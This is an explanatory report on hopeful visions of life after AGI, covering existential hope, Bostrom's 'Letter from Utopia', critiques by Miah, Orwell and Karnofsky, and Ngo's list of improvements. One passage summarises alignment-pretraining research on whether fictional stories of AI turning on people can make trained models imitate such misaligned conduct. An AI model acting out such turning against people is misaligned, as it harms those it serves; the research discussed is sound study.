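# Positive visions of life after AGI in existential-risk fiction and contests

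## What a positive vision of life after AGI is, and what it is for

A positive vision of life after AGI describes a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and life has gone well. AGI means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Authors have written such visions as letters, short stories, philosophical books, prize entries and scenario reports. Many of the best-known visions come from people who otherwise study how humanity might die out.

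Those people form a small, overlapping community. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, calls it Existential Risk Studies and describes several waves of researchers, who differed over key terms and the values behind their work. Much of the early theory came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and insistently about the dangers of advanced AI. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and many give high priority to humanity's survival. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Foresight Institute, both nonprofits, have done the most to commission hopeful work. FLI campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Foresight, which has studied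 the uses of emerging technologies for 40 years according to its *Existential Hope Podcast*, has always leaned more towards the benefits.

For years the existential-risk community wrote mainly about what could go wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky published hopeful pieces in 2008 and 2009, but organised efforts came later. Moore (2018) introduced ExistentialHope.com, a website whose founders wanted to make good futures more likely by getting people to imagine them clearly. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a contest for fictional worlds in which AGI has gone well. FLI wrote in its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, that outsiders often took it for an "existential risk organisation", but that reducing risk was only half of its mission.

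### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and what a vision has to explain depends on the definition. Anna Yelizarova, who helped run the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, defined AGI as an AI at least as good as a human at every task in the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term. It describes "powerful AI" instead, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is close to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The essay takes for granted that alignment, the task of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend,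 has succeeded, since a world with a powerful and unaligned AI belongs to the discussion of risks.

A utopia is a society that its author describes as far better than any existing one. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 from the Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". The spelling "eutopia" keeps only the second meaning. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, uses a narrower definition that suits the works discussed here. He means futures much better than the present that draw on greater wealth, knowledge and technology, and he excludes experimental communities and proposals for policy changes today.

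### Existential risk and existential hope

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of the definition covers disasters that leave survivors, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) showed that the definition has trouble with a totalitarian takeover of the earth that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent, but if it doesn't count, the definition leaves out the kind of event the concept exists to cover. They instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where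 expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

For example, suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, a ruined one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Now suppose the regime takes over and life under it is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that people will one day overthrow it, which would restore the original even odds. The expected value is now 0.1 × 50 = 5. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes nine-tenths of the expected value, even though recovery is still possible. If the regime later becomes impossible to overthrow, the expected value drops from 5 to 0, which is a second catastrophe.

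If people overthrow the regime, the expected value of the future rises from 5 back to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, which is 10% in this example. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because the expected value of the planet's future may have risen sharply when life appeared.

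Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gave the idea a sharper threshold: the gain must be "comparable to or greater than the existing expected value" of humanity's future. She also showed that existential hope and existential risk often describe the same situation. If the odds are even, as before, and the outcome depends entirely on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, success would raise expected value from 50 to 100, a eucatastrophe, and failure would cut it to 0, a catastrophe. Anyone who improves those odds both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. But if success is already 95% likely, it would add only 5 to an expected value of 95, while failure would still destroy all of it, so only the language of risk fits.

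Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people who try to make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes are working on existential hope, as distinct from existential risk. Greaves found the connection to hope obscure, since preparing for further dangers is a form of risk reduction. She also left open whether there are any eucatastrophes, or very good turns of events, that people can do much to bring about. The definition therefore gives a reason to look for eucatastrophes but doesn't help anyone find one. The phrase "existential hope" is also now used more loosely. In the 2015 paper it means a probability, which doesn't depend on anyone feeling hopeful. The Foresight Institute's program of the same name uses "hope" in the everyday sense. According to its *Existential Hope* page, the program aims to "empower coordination towards flourishing futures", and it invites experts onto its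 podcast to share what a positive future looks like to them.

### Why write them

Authors most readily defend positive visions as a source of motivation. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a page on Yudkowsky's attempt to say what would keep life worth living once suffering and scarcity are gone, warns that if no one can imagine a future worth living in, people may lose the will to work for it. Amodei makes a similar case to a wider public, arguing that fear motivates people but "we need hope as well". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he recalled wanting to give people something inspiring to fight for, which he thought both enthusiasts for faster AI and safety advocates had failed to do. These arguments rest on an everyday view of psychology, and the essays do not settle the empirical question of whether a hopeful picture keeps people at work longer than a frightening one.

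The claim that positive visions give society direction is more ambitious. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who presented the FLI contest with Yelizarova, compared society to a person. Someone with long-term goals lives differently from someone who goes through random motions each day, and a parent who thinks only of accidents will miss a child's opportunities. Aguirre conceded that nobody will live in the world they picture, but held that having a goal brings people closer to it than having none. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes hopeful stories as both "compass and catalyst", combining the claims about direction and motivation. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Workshops Reports* make the strongest claim, that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine".

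That last claim is false if taken literally. Nobody in 1800 imagined the modern world, and people made it anyway. The campaign that eradicated smallpox had an exact goal but needed no picture of a good society. Aguirre's weaker version, that people should weigh opportunities along with dangers, is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how much detail a useful goal needs.

A third purpose is to show what is at stake. Karnofsky argues that people who consider only how badly things could go will make skewed decisions and fail to feel the importance of humanity's long-run path. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 unit if the future would have been worth 100, and 50 if it would have been worth 5,000. *Flourishing futures*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says that knowing how good the future could be helps people decide how much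 effort to put into protecting it. It adds that a clearer idea of good futures could help people recognise an unrecoverable dystopia, including, presumably, one that looked pleasant. The first use needs only a rough sense of scale, but the second requires a fairly detailed account of what makes a future good.

FLI also wanted better public messages. It argued that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the mere possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability, so they may come to oppose a technology altogether. In its view, reassuring people that experts can reduce the danger does not solve this, because it gives them no reason to accept any danger at all. Only a picture of the benefits gives them a reason, and FLI hoped the winning worlds would provide such pictures.

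An AI company could use the same argument to sell its products, and Amodei knew this. He gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI. First, market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend on what people do. Second, companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. Third, people who write about life after AGI are tempted to pose as prophets. Fourth, a science-fiction tone puts most readers off and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. If he is right about the first, describing the benefits can do little to change what happens, and is mostly useful for morale. The case for using a vision to set direction is strongest where markets will not produce a good outcome on their own, for instance in how countries share the gains or who holds power.

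A newer reason to write positive visions is their possible effect on language models, which learn from text that includes many stories of AI turning on people and may imitate the AIs in them. Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), added invented documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's training data and cut its misalignment score on multiple-choice questions from 45% to 9%. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, along with documents about the principles it sets for its own model, improved alignment in situations unlike those in the training text.

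OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its researchers trained one model on 230,000 of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither, then gave all three the usual training in reasoning. The models differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but their average scores did not differ significantly on realistic tasks they carried out as agents. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, add that one more story is a negligible share of training text. They were defending gloomy scenarios, but the point applies equally to cheerful ones. The documents OpenAI tested show an AI choosing the honest course in a difficult situation, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect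 of portraits of a good society.

### Target or mood

A vision can serve some of these purposes and not others. One that lifts people's spirits, for example, may not help them choose between two laws. To keep this difference clear, this report applies its own test, which does not come from any of the works discussed here.

A vision is a target if it is definite enough to guide choices, which means meeting four conditions. It must rule out some futures. It must give anyone who accepts it a reason to choose one grant, law or research project available now over another. It must include steps that lead from the present towards the future it describes. And people must be able to check whether those steps are working before that future arrives. A vision that meets none of these conditions but still gives people hope or energy is a mood. Many visions will meet one or two.

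The goal "no one dies of cancer" excludes every future in which cancer still kills, and anyone can check progress towards it because health authorities count cancer deaths each year. It names no steps, but Amodei describes the obstacles. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time however clever the experimenter is, good data are scarce, and human trials can last for years. Someone who accepts both the goal and this account has a reason to fund better measuring instruments and quicker trials, and to doubt that smarter software alone will be enough. The steps are then to build the instruments, develop candidate treatments, run trials, and deliver the treatments to patients who cannot pay.

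"Everyone flourishes" excludes famine and torture, but very little else until someone says what flourishing is. A monk and a racing driver can both endorse it. So can a campaigner who wants to halt AI development and an executive who wants to speed it up, each convinced that the other's policy would prevent it. The phrase therefore gives them no way to choose between the options they disagree about, no steps to take and no way to measure progress. An author can choose a measure, such as years of healthy life or answers to a survey on life satisfaction, but then the measure determines what people aim for, and critics will ask whether it captures what "flourishing" meant.

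A target isn't necessarily good. Human extinction would also ensure that no one dies of cancer, and a dictatorship with excellent hospitals might too. The vaguer sentence at least expresses why anyone wants the cure. Authors often write both kinds of sentence in the same passage, so a reader has to sort them line by line. *A future where everyone is okay*, an EA Forum post by someone who wants to fight for something as well as against extinction, begins its description of a good world with the statement that everyone is okay, and two sentences later adds that no one has dementia or cancer.

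A vision that sets a mood rather than a target can still be useful. FLI's contest required a dated timeline from 2022 to 2045, which pushed entrants towards naming steps. The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program offered $10,000 in 2026 for a meme, short video or other brief item about a realistic and hopeful future, and said it would judge entries on clarity, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and how widely people would want to share them. An entry could win that prize without favouring any policy, and could still persuade a student who had only heard about disaster to work on the problem.

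## Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" and the appeal to what we cannot imagine

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes to present-day humans in the voice of someone who does not exist yet. He dates the first version to about 2006, but the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded, has a *Letter from Utopia* (2005) on a page dated 31 December of that year. The journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology* published the letter in April 2008, and Bostrom was still revising it in 2020. He had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and he wrote the letter to make readers share the transhumanist desire for people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The letter barely mentions AI, apart from a reference to "artificial persons" whom humans might one day create.

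The narrator signs the letter "Your Possible Future Self" and tells the reader, "I hope you will become me." The narrator also speaks for a population of possible people, including the futures of children not yet born. None of them will exist unless the reader's generation acts. In the 2005 text, Bostrom compares the letter to an invitation to a ball that takes place only if the guest turns up.

The narrator then asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in prayer, in creative work or in conversation on a terrace at night. At the height of such a moment, people think "Why can't it be like this always?" Within an hour the "soot" of ordinary life has settled on the experience, and before long they stop believing that life could be like that. But the narrator calls the memory hopelessly inadequate, no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is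 to the sun.

"Letter from Utopia" never describes daily life. In the 2005 version, the narrator starts to look around but breaks off with "But never mind what my eyes see!" In the 2020 version, the narrator mentions games, "lusty things" and having read every human library, but never says who governs or what people quarrel about. Near the end, the narrator gives playful answers to a list of questions, saying, for instance, that tragedy in Utopia is a snowman melting in spring.

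The narrator says more about what people must change in themselves. They must secure life by attacking the causes of early death, then ageing, and eventually by moving the mind to something more durable than a body. They must expand cognition, including music, humour and eroticism as well as general intelligence. They must also elevate well-being, by finding enjoyments no human has yet felt as well as ending misery. The narrator is cautious about this last change, warning that every emotion has a function and that "fools will build fools' paradises".

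Bostrom (2008) discussed the same three capacities in academic prose in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one of them far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology.

### Concrete and sublime utopias

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses the letter in an essay, divides visions of utopia into concrete and sublime. Concrete visions are specific and human-scale, like his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith mainly objects that such visions are too small. He quotes Bostrom's picture of great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing extra bananas among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas but would have missed nearly all the other advantages of becoming human.

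Sublime utopias are meant to be beyond our present understanding. This avoids the apes' mistake but can leave the vision empty. Carlsmith compares a heaven where angels sing and families reunite with a heaven of eternal union with God, which is harder to fault but harder to want. He thinks the letter is the best sublime utopia he has encountered, because Bostrom gives it content by asking readers to take an experience they already value and imagine going much further in the same direction. Carlsmith calls this "extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments" and thinks it could work for relationships and communities too. The result would be strange, but he expects that anyone who fully understood it would recognise what they had loved in the original moment.

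Unlike the letter, Bostrom's academic paper tries to describe a posthuman life. In its early stages, "you" give up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a first novel, and you leave the old friends who talk about football in the pub for people with more serious interests. At 170 you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. A reader who likes the pub may well not want this life. The letter avoids that objection because readers bring their own best moments to it.

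### The argument

Without its imagery, the letter contains an argument in four steps:

1. People's best moments really happen, and they show how good life can be.
2. Those moments are nowhere near the best that any mind could have.
3. So a far better life is possible.
4. So people have reason to bring it about.

Bostrom wrote that the version in his paper "is not meant to be deductive". He wanted to make the conclusion plausible and accepted that new information could overturn it, so it is fairer to ask how likely each step is than whether it follows with certainty.

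It is hard to deny that blissful moments happen. Carlsmith adds that nobody has to treat them as mystical insight; it is enough that something in the brain changed in a direction people care about. But these moments don't show that a whole life could be blissful, just as a sprinter's top speed of 44 kilometres an hour doesn't show that a person could run a marathon at that speed. Bostrom agrees that present-day humans are "not built for lasting bliss" and suspects that too much of it would make them manic. He answers that differently built minds might stay blissful and still respond sensibly to the world, guided by the difference between good and better feelings instead of by pleasure and pain.

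Andy Miah, a scholar of science communication, doubted that bliss was the right starting point. Miah (2007) replied as "Your Previous Self" in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, which the journal printed in the same issue as Bostrom's letter. He wrote that the love between him and his partner had grown through hardship, so he couldn't separate the bliss from the difficulties. He thought the hardship of raising a child was worth having but that of kidney stones was not, and most of his own hardships had been of the first kind. He had also learned things from moments of "extreme banality" that nobody would list among their best.

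This is a serious objection to using peak moments as a guide. Much of what people value takes years and includes long stretches that feel unremarkable, and someone who planned a life by its peaks would leave most of that out. The objection is weaker against the three transformations. A person with a longer life and a better memory could still raise children, and the posthuman in Bostrom's paper, early on, still gets angry when anger is justified. The letter's narrator goes further, boasting that "every second" is overwhelmingly good. Miah himself suspected that the narrator had something richer than happiness and was describing it badly.

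### How much better life could be

Human brains are unlikely to mark the upper limit of experience. Carlsmith points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that its signals travel at hundreds of metres per second at most, both far below what physics allows. Small changes in its chemistry greatly affect how life feels. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe has explored none of it but could reasonably expect to find valuable things there. Bostrom argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is likewise so much larger than the range of human ones that it probably contains some very great goods.

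Comparing human life to a valley in a larger, unexplored country supports a weaker conclusion than the letter needs. If posthumans could still choose to live as humans do, the best life open to them would be at least as good as the best human life, but it might be only slightly better. Bostrom also accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. Power and signal speed affect how much a brain can process, but nobody knows how the value of an experience grows with processing. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human values are small. People may be unable to care about anything much deeper or more intense than what they already have.

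Miah instead doubted whether anything in Utopia was unimaginable, since people pictured human flight in the myth of Icarus long before anyone built an aircraft. Bostrom's paper suggests the reply that imagining a capacity exists is different from grasping what it would be like to have it. A child can know that adults fall in love and still have no idea why they make such a fuss about it.

The distance to Utopia is a further problem. In the 2005 text, the narrator calls the reader's best moment a landmark that "shows a direction", and says that if the tallest peak the reader knows is eight kilometres away, Utopia is another million light years beyond it. Over that distance, an error of one degree would leave a traveller some 17,000 light years off course. Although the figures are rhetorical, the best human moments could mislead in a similar way. They often combine pleasure with insight and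 affection, but further on these might separate, so that a mind gained pleasure and lost everything else. The narrator's remedy is to go "one step at a time". That is sensible, but it means people must rely on their judgement at each stage, with little guidance from the vision of Utopia.

Bostrom also makes a more modest claim that these doubts do not affect. He notes that some people, within the normal human range, enjoy far greater well-being than most ever do. Most people could therefore have far better lives without any new kinds of feeling.

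### Whether the posthuman would still be you

The argument that utopia is worth bringing about, and not just possible, depends on who benefits. The narrator appeals mainly to self-interest, since the reader is supposed to become the narrator. Bostrom saw that the reader might not survive the change. In his example, Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life, but if Bloggs had to lose his memories, goals and personality to become Haydn, there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy it.

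Bostrom argued that becoming posthuman could be different if the change were gradual and freely chosen at each step, added capacities without removing old ones, and preserved the person's memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. He compared it to growing up. An adult is vastly more capable than the infant they once were, and few people think that growing up killed the infant. One weakness of the comparison is that nobody asks an infant for consent, and an infant has no plans or commitments to lose. An adult can reasonably ask which of theirs would last.

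Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, raised a harder version of the problem, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose that being the same person over time is only continuity of memory, character and so on. A computer that ran a copy of your mind could then be you. But if two computers each ran a copy, the copies would be different people, so they couldn't both be you, and neither would have the better claim. By this reasoning you would have ceased to exist, even though you would have survived if there had been only one copy. Parfit thought it absurd to regard this as being as bad as death, and concluded that if identity is only continuity, identity isn't what matters.

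The alternative is that identity is something more than continuity, such as a soul. It would then make sense to care intensely about your own survival, but there would be little reason to expect a soul to follow the pattern of your mind into a machine. Weir concludes that transhumanists need this view of identity to explain why anyone should want to become posthuman, but need the opposite view to explain how that is possible.

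Weir aimed this at people who want to replace the whole nervous system with artificial parts, and he leaves open how far it applies to anyone else. It therefore applies to the narrator's hope of moving minds to "more durable media" but not clearly to a drug that slows ageing. Parfit also allowed that you can reasonably want some future person to remember your life and carry out your plans, though you have less reason to want this as your connections to that person weaken. A present-day reader's connections to a being a million light years beyond them could be very weak.

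A reader could set aside self-interest and want such lives to exist for their own sake, whoever lives them. That would fit the unborn children and artificial persons for whom the narrator also speaks, but it is a different and more disputed argument. If those possible people never exist, nobody has missed out, and philosophers disagree about whether a possible person's happiness is a reason to create them. Bostrom's use of "you" throughout lets the reader overlook that dispute.

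### Who gets to decide

Miah was uneasy about the narrator's authority. He asked who had chosen this person to speak for everyone, and observed that people who thought themselves superior to others had a terrible record. To the narrator's opening hope that humanity was "at peace and in prosperity", he replied that there was little peace and that prosperity was very unevenly spread. In a postscript he invented a second letter, in which the Utopians' own successors wrote "It's all gone wrong!" and advised humans to ignore the first. The joke makes a fair point. An author can have an imaginary descendant endorse any future, so the narrator's assurance that the reader would feel at home in Utopia is not evidence that they would.

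In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who work in the environmental humanities, object to the ideal behind the letter. The book's last chapter is called "Opening the 'Letter from Utopia'". An earlier chapter, "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk", draws on existentialist philosophers, for whom people care about themselves and one another as vulnerable, mortal beings. Bostrom's posthuman, Schuster and Woods write, seems to keep everything good about that condition without its burdens. They see no obligation to put "transhuman transcendence" ahead of better ways of "living and dying together".

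This is not a very strong criticism of longer life. The narrator never promises immortality and says only that any death before the end of the universe would be premature if life was good. Caring may well depend on being able to lose things, but it doesn't follow that eighty years is the right amount of time to have them.

Schuster and Woods's objection about power is better. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, they credited Bostrom with imagination but complained that he allows only one story, in which humanity either reaches a utopian superintelligence or fails. They also found little in the field about consent and participation. The letter supports their point about consent. Bostrom treats humanity as one person who needs to grow up, but billions of people who disagree can't consent to being changed the way one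 person can, and some of them would get the new capacities years before others. The narrator of the 2020 version calls political matters "decisive" but declines to advise on them.

The complaint about a single story leads back to the letter's argument, because whether a peaceful world that never enhanced anyone would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition depends on how much better posthuman life could be. The valley only partly supports the letter's claim on that point.

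### What the letter helps anyone choose

The appeal for longer, healthier life comes close to being a target. It excludes futures in which people accept ageing, and a funder who follows the narrator's advice to "train your biggest gun on aging" has a reason to prefer research on ageing to another treatment for a single disease. There is a rough order of work, and researchers can check progress by counting healthy years. None of this requires a Utopia beyond imagination, and many people already want it, though how many depends on the question. In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% said they would like to live to 100 or more, yet 64% said reaching that age would be worth a strict diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress.

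The other two transformations offer much less guidance. A neuroscientist who wants to "expand cognition" learns nothing about where to begin or which changes to refuse. On well-being, the narrator recommends going slowly until people "have the wisdom to do it right", and Miah asked how anyone would know when that was. Bostrom gave no test, and his narrator says there is "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap" and offers only an assurance that a much better life is possible.

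Carlsmith accepts this limit. He thinks people should not spend much time now working out what utopia looks like, and should instead protect the chance that wiser successors will build it. He thinks the letter is useful for showing how much is at stake. That may persuade someone to work on reducing existential risk, but it won't help them choose between working on pandemics and working on AI.

Other readers have taken a similarly general message from the letter. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a guide to his work on the EA Forum, reduces it to one sentence: "The future could be very big and very wonderful." Daniel Speyer cut the letter down to a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering of songs and readings for mostly nonreligious people. His excerpt begins with the moment of bliss and goes straight to the soot.

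## Why descriptions of utopia read badly

The narrator of Bostrom's letter never describes an ordinary day in Utopia. Writers who do describe one have usually done it badly. George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), complained about this in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", an essay for the left-wing British weekly *Tribune*. *Tribune* published the essay on 20 December 1943, not in 1948 as Karnofsky says. The wartime date fits Orwell's mention of men who would bleed to death in the Russian snow that Christmas Day.

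### Happiness by contrast

Orwell began with an exception, Charles Dickens, who he thought could make happiness convincing. He thought the poor Cratchit family in *A Christmas Carol* really do seem to enjoy their dinner, at which "the wolf is at the door, but he is wagging his tail." They are happy because a full dinner is so rare for them.

George Orwell thought writers had little left to describe once they removed hardship. In H. G. Wells's novels of the future, war, dirt, disease and overwork have vanished. Orwell agreed that everyone wants to be rid of these things, but doubted that anyone wanted to live in the result, a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms". He found a "watery melancholy" in William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, where everybody is kind and reasonable. Jonathan Swift wrote devastatingly about human beings in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the wise horses he admired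 are dreary. Preachers, too, can describe hell in terrifying detail but fall back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss" to describe heaven.

Orwell argued that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only as relief from something worse. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. Medieval songs about spring were merry because spring brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. People worn out by labour pictured heaven as endless rest. Descriptions of utopia read badly because permanent happiness lacks this contrast.

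His examples support a narrower claim. In the spring songs and the heaven of rest, the contrast is partly with the listener's own life. A hungry reader can enjoy a picture of plenty even if nobody in it has ever been hungry. If so, a utopia should appeal most to people who lack what it offers, and less once they have it. That would explain why old utopias often don't appeal to modern readers, but it doesn't show that lasting happiness is unimaginable. Some happiness also isn't relief, since people enjoy music without first suffering from its absence.

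Orwell didn't want socialists to give up. He suggested that their real objective was human brotherhood, and that happiness might always be a by-product. In *Happiness*, Dwan (2018) finds Orwell less settled on this, since he also treated happiness as the fundamental goal of socialism while fearing that people destroy it by pursuing it. But Orwell's comparison with peace holds up well, because people in 1943 could work to stop the killing without knowing in detail what a peaceful world would be like.

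### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia have three faults: they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Dullness is the one Orwell came closest to naming. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, friends grow close by suffering through things together, and jokes are often at someone's expense, but a world without conflict seems to have no room for any of this. Utopias sound homogeneous because an author who describes daily life has to pick a particular way of living, and only a small fraction of readers will want it. They sound alien because readers value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and notice that something is missing. Karnofsky suspects most people of a thousand years ago would have taken an accurate description of today's world for a horrible dystopia. Other writers go further and argue that a truly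 good future would have to disturb us.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community that runs on behavioural science. Karnofsky relies on Wikipedia's summary, in which members work about four hours a day at jobs they choose and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. He grants that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement for most people, yet he pictures fake smiles and a "vague, ominous pressure not to complain". The community also raises children collectively and forbids members to thank one another, because the credit for any achievement belongs to the group. Counsellors help members follow a "Walden Code" of self-control. These details make the picture worse for Karnofsky, who by this point finds the community hard to tell apart from *Brave New World*.

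It is hard to judge any novel fairly from a plot summary, which leaves out whatever might have made the place persuasive. But the pressure Karnofsky senses is at least partly real. A speaker in Skinner's book asks how "the individual can be induced" to behave in the way that is best for the group, and proposes to find out by experiment, so a reader who suspects that someone has engineered the members' contentment is right.

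Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) presents a rich and peaceful world as a nightmare. Karnofsky thinks this sort of reversal practically "writes itself", because readers of any detailed account of a much-changed society already worry about the three faults. Huxley exaggerates them. The state raises every child, and a boy recalls how horrible it was to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. When the Savage, an outsider, rejects this comfort, the official Mustapha Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy. Mond lists what that includes, such as cancer, typhoid and torture, and the Savage replies that he claims them all.

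The joke is fair, but Huxley's world would be bad however well anyone described it. Its rulers stunt embryos to produce contented labourers and condition children in their sleep. The novel is therefore weak evidence that every good future would read as a dystopia. It better supports Karnofsky's point about homogeneity, because much of the horror would go if people could refuse. He notes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, while anyone who prefers monogamy can generally still have it. He thinks these changes have done more good than harm.

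### What Karnofsky's poll found

Karnofsky also tested descriptions of utopia on the public. He gathered the most appealing ones he could find, wrote some himself, and surveyed several hundred people through Positly, an online service that recruits study participants. Every complete utopia averaged below 4 on a 5-point scale. Single properties did much better. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or more.

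The highest-scoring utopia was about freedom. People in it may do whatever they want, including buying and selling anything and choosing their children's education, as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. This surprised Karnofsky because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written about government scored very badly.

The winning description also stated that everyone could afford whatever they wanted, had strong friendships and felt happy and fulfilled, so its high score doesn't show how much respondents cared about the freedom. But a version without the happy ending still came third, so freedom probably accounted for a good part of the appeal.

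Several hundred left-leaning internet users don't represent humanity, and a better writer might have produced utopias that scored higher. The averages also don't show how opinions were spread. A score of 3.5 could mean that everyone found a world fairly attractive, or that half gave it 5 and half gave it 2. Karnofsky's point about homogeneity would predict the second pattern, which would mean that some people had found their utopia. His essays also include no score for a description of present-day life, so it's hard to say whether respondents disliked these worlds or rarely give anything a 4.

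The gap between properties and whole worlds is the most useful result. It has more than one possible cause, but simple arithmetic might explain much of it. Suppose a utopia has ten properties, each of which appeals to 90% of readers, and that liking one doesn't predict liking the others. Then only about 35% of readers (0.9^10) will like all ten. If one disliked property is enough to spoil a world, most readers will reject a world built entirely from popular ones. The true drop is probably smaller, because real tastes overlap and readers forgive some flaws.

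The three properties that Karnofsky quotes are also all absences: no hunger, no violent conflict, no discrimination. Orwell had made much the same point about Wells, that people want to abolish the evils he abolished but don't want to live in the world he replaced them with. Because the popular properties were both short and negative, the poll can't show whether people preferred short lists or the removal of evils. A fairer comparison would include single positive features, such as "everyone has close friends" or "everyone makes art".

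### A list instead of a world

In *Characterising utopia* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled a long list of ways the future could improve on the present. He preferred a list partly because Karnofsky had found that merely describing a utopia made it sound centralised and imposed from above. Ngo sorted the improvements into individual lives, relationships, and humanity overall. He thought transhumanists wrote too much about individual happiness, longevity and intelligence, when most people say that relationships give their lives meaning. So his list includes new kinds of emotion and an end to ageing, but also friendships that last for centuries and an end to loneliness.

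Ngo hesitated to publish the essay because it felt naive and its parts did not form a single story. He decided this was acceptable because grand narratives are more seductive but also more likely to miss the point completely.

A list also lets its author avoid some difficult decisions. Ngo put the changes he was unsure about in a separate section. People might have complete privacy or almost no secrets, share a purpose or live in radically different ways, and keep separate minds or merge them. A novelist can't leave these questions open for long, because the story has to show how its characters live. Even the improvements Ngo endorsed may conflict. He worried that as people spend less time earning necessities, they have more time for zero-sum contests over status. Growing wealth could then undermine the close communities he hoped for. A reader who approves of every item may therefore be approving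 of an impossible combination.

A list still provides better targets than a portrait of a whole society. The goal "no one goes hungry", like "no one dies of cancer", leaves the steps to be worked out, but it is definite enough to help someone choose between farm policies or aid programmes. Ngo's hope for new types of happiness is much harder to use, since nobody knows how to begin or what to measure. The high scores for single properties suggest that people could agree on quite a few goals without agreeing on a utopia.

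### From the familiar to the perfect

Karnofsky thinks writers who describe a complete utopia face a trade-off. Abstract descriptions of freedom and choice let readers assume they will keep whatever they like about their present lives, but give them little to picture. He cites Bostrom's letter and the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of voluntary communities as examples. More detailed descriptions are vivid, but they start to sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

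To get around this, he offers a spectrum of worlds and lets readers look for their own place on it. The conservative end is today's world without cancer. Almost nobody will object to that, and readers can also remove hunger, racism or anything else they consider plainly bad, but the result isn't inspiring. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people regard as a dystopia.

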